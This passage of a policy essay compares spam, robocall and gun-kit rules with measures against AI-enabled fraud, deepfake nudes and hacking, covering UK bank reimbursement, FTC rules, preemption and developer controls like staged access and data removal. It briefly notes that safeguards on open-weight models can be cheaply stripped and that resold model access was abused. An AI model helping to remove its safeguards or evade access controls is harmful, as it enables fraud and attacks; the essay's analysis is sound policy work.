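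The act makes this imbalance worse by protecting platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. US copyright law also encourages quick removals, but it lets the person who posted the material contest the claim, and it makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Congress could have included similar safeguards in the act, although a victim might reasonably fear a process that put her image back online while the two sides argued.

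A useful evaluation of the act would have to report how long removals take, how often the same image reappears, and how many requests are false, because the number of removals alone will not show whether the act works. The number of false requests will be hard to get if platforms comply without checking.

### Laws against making the images

British law goes further than the American act by punishing people who make these images. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it illegal to share intimate fakes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then created offenses of making such an image of an adult without consent and of asking someone else to make one. The second offense covers people who order an image from a service, even if they don't know how the service works.

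These offenses can apply before anyone has shared an image, but police will rarely discover an image that stays on one person's laptop. The offenses may be most useful once an image has leaked and investigators can show who made it but not who posted it.

In December 2025 the British government said that it would also ban "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Australia's government had announced a similar plan in September. Such bans target suppliers, as the rules on gun kits did. Many of these services advertise openly, take payments and do little else, so lawmakers can define them without covering all image software. A rule for general image models that can also produce nudes is much harder to write, because those models have many lawful uses. A ban on suppliers also can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

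Prosecutors may be able to act against some suppliers without a new law. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of nudification websites under California's existing law on unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. That figure counts visits rather than images, but it suggests that action against a few suppliers could affect many users. The lasting effect would depend largely on how quickly other suppliers replaced them, as with Storm's spam and McColo's customers.

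The effect of any of these laws will be hard to measure. Police figures may rise after a new offense is created because victims can now report it. Surveys that ask people whether anyone has made or shared a fake image of them would be better, but they would miss victims who don't know. Traffic to the main websites could show whether a ban on tools had reduced their use, if researchers also checked whether users had moved to other sites or to software on their own computers.

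### The FTC's impersonation rule

Since April 2024 an FTC rule has prohibited falsely posing as a business or a government agency. The rule doesn't mention AI, so it treats a cloned voice the same as a forged letterhead. Such scams were already illegal as fraud and as deceptive business practices, so the rule is an example of what Dickinson calls double banning.

The rule's main purpose was to make it easier to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use a part of the FTC Act that it had long relied on to win refunds for consumers. The agency can still seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court when someone breaks one of its specific rules. A rule against something already illegal can therefore be worthwhile, provided the defendant has assets the FTC can reach.

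The FTC said in April 2025 that it had brought five cases under the rule in its first year and shut down 13 websites that impersonated the agency. Five cases are very few compared with the number of such scams. Reported losses to impostors of all kinds rose roughly 9%, from about $2.7 billion in 2023 to $2.95 billion in 2024. These totals are poor evidence of what the rule achieved, because it covered only part of 2024 and only some of these scams, and because the totals depend on who reports a loss. But they show no sign of a large early effect.

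The rule also doesn't cover the scam most associated with voice cloning, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether companies should be liable for supplying tools or services that they know, or have reason to know, someone is using for illegal impersonation. This would have put a duty on intermediaries, including some AI companies. A voice-cloning company might then check whether a customer has permission to copy a voice, but it could also turn away legitimate customers if it couldn't tell what counted as a reason to know.

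### Should there be one national standard?

State laws on AI have multiplied, and some politicians and companies want the federal government to override many of them. In 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their main tax bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with laws the administration considers onerous could also lose some broadband funding. The order calls for a bill to create a national standard.

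The order can't preempt state laws by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to preempt them. The order also says the proposed bill should leave some state laws alone, including those that protect children, so the bill may not affect every state law on sexual images.

The case for a national standard is strongest for rules about how companies build AI models. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so a strict rule in one state can change what people get in the others, whose voters had no say in it. State rules could also conflict, and complying with many different ones is hardest for small companies. If each state's requirements cost $20,000 a year to follow, all 50 would cost $1 million, which a giant company could easily afford but a startup might not have.

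This argument is much weaker for laws against what people do with a model. If one state punishes a man for publishing a fake nude of his neighbor and another state does not, the model's developer doesn't have to change anything. Rules for platforms fall in between, because a site can follow different removal deadlines in different states, but at some expense.

In *You Have 9,870 Unread Messages*, an Issues in Science and Technology podcast episode, Coyne says that AI companies and the Trump administration now "sound exactly like" the advertisers and politicians who wanted the 2003 spam law to override state rules. She sees some merit in the argument for consistency but is suspicious of it because it tends to serve companies more than users.

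Coyne's strongest argument is that the movement against spam faded once federal law stopped states from experimenting. She adds that the law's definition covered only commercial email, so regulators couldn't respond as spam spread to texts and social media. A national standard may be hard to improve if it also ends the pressure to improve it. This is plausible, but the movement could also have faded because filters made spam less annoying.

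State laws had not visibly slowed spam before they were preempted, so the spam case doesn't show that preemption made the problem much worse. But preemption prevented anyone from learning whether California's opt-in rule would have worked better. Losing the chance to learn this way seems to matter more for AI, because states are trying different approaches and there is little evidence about which ones work.

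A national standard can leave room for stricter state laws. The 1991 robocall law set national rules but let states impose tighter ones on calls within their borders. Congress could similarly set one standard for how developers test and document their models, and leave states free to punish fraud, impersonation and the sharing of sexual images. Companies would still face some differences between states, mainly in rules for platforms. The spam law, by contrast, replaced state rules with federal ones, and the 2025 clause would have stopped states from regulating AI for a decade even if Congress passed no rules of its own.

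## Which earlier measures could work against AI-enabled abuse?

Duties on phone companies and banks are the earlier measures most likely to work against AI-enabled fraud, because scammers still have to reach victims and collect their money. Controls on AI models help most while only a few companies have models with a dangerous ability, and are much less effective once anyone can download such a model. AI-generated sexual images are harder to deal with, because people can make them without a phone company or a bank.

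### Six measures and their conditions

| Measure | Earlier result | What it depended on | Does AI-enabled abuse fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for offenders | Spam trials tended to precede less spam, but robocallers rarely paid fines | An offender the authorities can reach | Often for sexual images, rarely for fraud or hacking from abroad |
| Consent rules | Canadian companies sent less marketing email, but professional spammers carried on | A sender with a name and a business to protect | Yes for sales and political calls, no for fraud |
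| Duties on intermediaries | Blocking helped end the car-warranty calls | A business that offenders need and regulators can punish | Yes for calls, payments and websites, no for software on the offender's own computer |
| Identity checks and licensing of suppliers | California police found fewer ghost guns | A few visible sellers and a product that is hard to copy | Yes for hosted AI services, no for open-weight models |
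| Tools that refuse | Image software rejects banknotes, with unknown effect on counterfeiting | A reliable sign of forbidden use | Sometimes for images, rarely for emails |
| Blocking of payments | Sales of counterfeit software collapsed | Few banks willing to take the money | Partly, because victims can also pay in cash or cryptocurrency |

Penalties should deter people who make fake sexual images better than they deterred robocallers. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbor lives within reach of the local police, and she may be able to guess who did it. He probably also has a job and a reputation to lose.

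Refusal works best when a forbidden request looks different from lawful ones and few people have a lawful reason to make it. Copying banknotes met both conditions. Turning a photograph of a real person into a nude nearly meets them, so a hosted image service could refuse all such requests and turn away few customers who have a lawful purpose.

A scam email, by contrast, looks like any other persuasive email. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to read an employee's public profiles, then to write her a friendly message. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the model cannot detect that the attacker will combine them. But the company that runs the model can look at many requests together. An account that writes to 10,000 strangers a day in the names of 40 banks is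 suspicious even if the emails are bland, though an offender can spread the work over many accounts.

### A cloned voice, a phone company and a bank

Suppose a fraudster abroad uses an online service to clone a young man's voice from a video he posted, then has an AI agent phone the man's grandmother in Ohio. Using the cloned voice, the agent says he is in jail and needs $5,000 for bail. She transfers the money to the account of a "mule," someone who passes on stolen money for a share.

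In this invented example, each attempt costs the fraudster $2, of which 10 cents pays for the voice and the rest pays for finding families, getting their phone numbers and making the calls. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and he keeps $3,000 of the $5,000. On average, he takes in $3 per attempt and makes a $1 profit.

The scammer doesn't expect to be arrested, so he wouldn't worry about a longer prison sentence for using AI or the rule requiring the grandmother's consent to an artificial voice. Police could arrest the mule, who lives in the United States, but the scammer would recruit another.

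The grandson's consent is more useful, because the voice-cloning service could check it, perhaps by asking the speaker to read out a sentence that changes each time. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies did not take even basic steps to prevent unauthorized cloning. On those four services, researchers easily copied voices from public audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

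In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate one of the six, Speechify, which it accused of relying on little more than a box that users tick to say they have permission. The federation also cited the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to impersonation scams in 2025. That total includes scams with no cloned voice, so it doesn't show how much money would be saved by better checks. But a consent check would take an honest customer perhaps a minute, so it is a reasonable requirement even if the benefit is modest.

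If the service refused to proceed without verifying both the grandson's consent and the fraudster's identity, the fraudster could go to a less careful service or use software on his own computer. He would keep making a profit until the voice cost $1.10, 11 times its current price.

The phone company and the bank can hurt him more, because they reduce his revenue. If the phone company blocks a third of his calls and he still bears the cost of those attempts, he only breaks even. The same happens if the bank stops a third of the payments. If both act, each can block less and still make the calls unprofitable. When the phone company blocks a fifth of the calls and the bank stops a fifth of the remaining payments, he takes in $1.92 per attempt and loses 8 cents.

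A scammer would try to avoid controls on phone calls and bank transfers. He could call through WhatsApp and ask for cash or cryptocurrency. SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) recounts how Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Florida, heard what sounded like her daughter crying after a car accident. A man posing as the daughter's lawyer told her to withdraw $15,000 for bail and not to tell the bank what it was for. She gave the cash to a courier. A bank clerk who asked the right question might have stopped this, but a system that checks only electronic transfers could not have. A courier also costs more than a transfer and can be arrested, so switching to cash still raises the scammer's cost per attempt.

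Some frauds are so lucrative that the price of a cloned voice doesn't matter. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company. A caller using the cloned voice of a well-known lawyer then confirmed the request, and the chairman had €95 million sent abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that Fideuram quickly noticed something wrong and that the authorities in three countries helped recover about €53 million. Another €36 million disappeared after the thieves converted it into cryptocurrency. The thieves would have profited even if the voice had cost €10,000, but fast action by banks took away more than half of their gains.

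### Making banks share the loss

The best evidence on payments comes from the United Kingdom. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money each pay half. *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) explains that US federal rules protect customers when someone steals from their accounts, but generally not when they authorized the payment themselves. An American bank therefore has less to gain from stopping the grandmother's transfer.

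Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found that losses to these scams were about 21% lower in the year after the duty began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell most at firms that had the highest fraud rates beforehand. Victims got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%.

The duty applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Some of the decline also came before the duty took effect. The Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR 2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) reports that losses in the first half of 2024 were 18% lower than a year earlier. Firms had known the final rules since December 2023 and may have prepared early, which is why Frontier Economics treated most of 2024 as a transition period. But losses might also have been falling for other reasons.

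Frontier Economics estimated that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. On those figures, the duty pays for itself only if it caused at least 60% to 77% of the fall. Frontier considers its estimate conservative because it expected fraud to grow without the duty, partly through AI. It also put no value on the distress that victims avoided.

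The duty makes the most difference to the firms that receive stolen money. Only the mule's bank can close his account, although the grandmother's bank can question her about a payment. Before the duty began, the mule's bank could leave most of the loss to other people. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that the rate of incoming fraud at smaller payment firms was then 41 times the rate at the 14 largest banking groups.

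The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence for critics' prediction that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. But only 24% of surveyed consumers knew about the policy, and it can't make people careless if they haven't heard of it. The risk may grow as more people learn about it.

The duty doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and Frontier Economics thought some fraud might have moved to methods outside the duty's scope. *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a separate problem for banks that recognize customers by voice or face. A criminal who uses AI to imitate a customer can try to fool the bank directly, without deceiving the customer.

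### What developers can control

A company that runs its model on its own computers can check who its customers are, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic has used these controls to offer the same underlying model in two forms, as described in its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This is more like licensing gun dealers than like the banknote detector, because the same request may be acceptable from one customer and not from another.

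Staged access of this kind also has the weaknesses of licensing. A licensed customer can lose control of an account or sell access to it, much as a trafficker can buy a gun legally and resell it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found attackers using illegally resold access to commercial models in the fall of 2026. They also used open-weight models, whose developers can't check customers or close accounts.

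Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
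| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Moonshot had found that the model became better at hacking as its general training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in the training text and practice tasks, and removed that material.

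The drop in the success rate from 90.5% to 81% raises an attacker's costs only slightly. If he pays the same for every task he tries, whether or not it succeeds, each working attack costs him about 12% more. If the price of AI keeps falling 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimated for exam questions, it will offset that increase in about 16 days. But the share of flaws that the model failed to exploit doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and a lower price doesn't help him if the model can't exploit those flaws however often he tries.

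How much risk the release added depends on which model it is compared with. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor but fewer than DeepSeek's model, so it may have added little to what people could already download. Without the cuts, it would have done better than both. Moonshot's stated principle is that its open models should not extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle slows the spread of new abilities but does not cap them, because each more capable closed model raises the level that an open one may reach.

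Removing the data should at least last longer than teaching the model to refuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small team with access to a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Restoring a missing skill takes more work, because the team has to find suitable material and train the model on it. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, the unaltered model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

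In the same tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten tries. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. A criminal who can't get past those safeguards might therefore achieve more with a weaker open model. The simulated network had no one defending it, so a real company with a security team would be a harder target.

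A developer can also delay the release. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. With a delay, lawful users still get the full model, but later, and defenders have time to fix vulnerabilities. The delay helps little if defenders don't use that time or if another company releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

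### Restrict the models or prepare for them?

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish controls on what AI can do and who can use it from "adaptation," which reduces the harm from AI abilities that are already available. Adaptation can make abuse harder or riskier to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. When a British bank refunds a scam victim, it limits the damage, and the cost of the refund gives the bank a reason to stop future scams.

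The researchers' main argument for adaptation is that controls on developers become less practical as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. A government trying to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more and smaller developers each year, eventually including individuals. They want adaptation to complement controls on models rather than replace them.

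Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model. For phishing, they recommend email filters, browsers that block malicious websites and staff training, all of which already work against human attackers. They still see some value in training models to refuse, because it deters casual offenders.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson disputes the view of AI as a normal technology. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. If he is right, waiting for harm to appear before preparing for it could allow serious damage, and restricting a few developers would be quicker than improving security at thousands of hospitals and schools.

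Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions on access to AI abilities are brittle because they depend on a single barrier. Limits on nuclear weapons work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep an ability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open models and license releases, which would take useful tools away from people who have done nothing wrong.

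A delay of a few months can still help defenders. If they repaired a tenth of their remaining weaknesses each month (an invented figure), a six-month delay would let them repair 47% before attackers got the new tool, while a two-month delay would let them repair only 19%. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and they call Anthropic's program of early access to Mythos important but insufficient. So they disagree with Thompson more about how much liberty to give up for extra time than about whether to seek it.

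The weakest part of their case is who has to do the adapting. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little about it. Restricting developers puts the burden on the companies that profit from AI, while adaptation often puts it on the people offenders target. British banks can spend £50 million a year on preventing fraud, but a rural hospital may have no one to install a fix.

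The case for earlier measures also depends on the type of abuse. Fraud has to get past a phone company or messaging service and usually a bank, so the argument for later defenses is convincing. The choice is less clear for hacking, because a delay helps only the defenders who use it. Later defenses do least against sexual images, so there is a stronger case for acting against the services that make them.

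### Where calls, spam and guns are poor guides

AI helps defenders as well as attackers, whereas cheap dialing did nothing to help people screen their calls and gun kits did not make police work easier. If AI makes it profitable for a thief to spend $50 looking for a flaw in a small company's program, the company can spend the same $50 first, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. The company also has the source code, which the thief may not have.

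Tools that automatically find software flaws, at a scale no person could match, are an encouraging precedent. These tools have been free to download for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders got more out of them than attackers did. They also recall that 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines in the internet's early years. An eventual advantage for defenders would not help people attacked before then.

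AI could weaken the filters that worked against robocalls and spam partly by detecting the same message sent many times. An AI agent can write a different message or hold a different conversation each time. Phone companies and mail providers would have to rely more on signs that are harder for the offender to change, such as the account, the network or the destination of the money.

Gun kits and open-weight models spread differently. When Polymer80 closed, its production of parts ended, and every new ghost gun still required somebody to make another frame. If Moonshot closed, people could keep copying its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost nothing. A kit also has one main use, whereas the same model can write a scam, a sales letter and a hospital's software. Licensing every user of such a model would therefore burden far more lawful activity than background checks on kit buyers.

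Legislators also have less time. The 1991 definition of an autodialer lasted three decades before the Supreme Court narrowed it, and New York's law on 3D printers may not take full effect until 2029. If a legislature restricted every AI model above a fixed score on a hacking test, the rule could cover one company's product when it passed and dozens of free models by the time it took effect. A law requiring a bank to refund a stolen $5,000 would not need updating as AI models improved, because it would apply whatever software the thief used.
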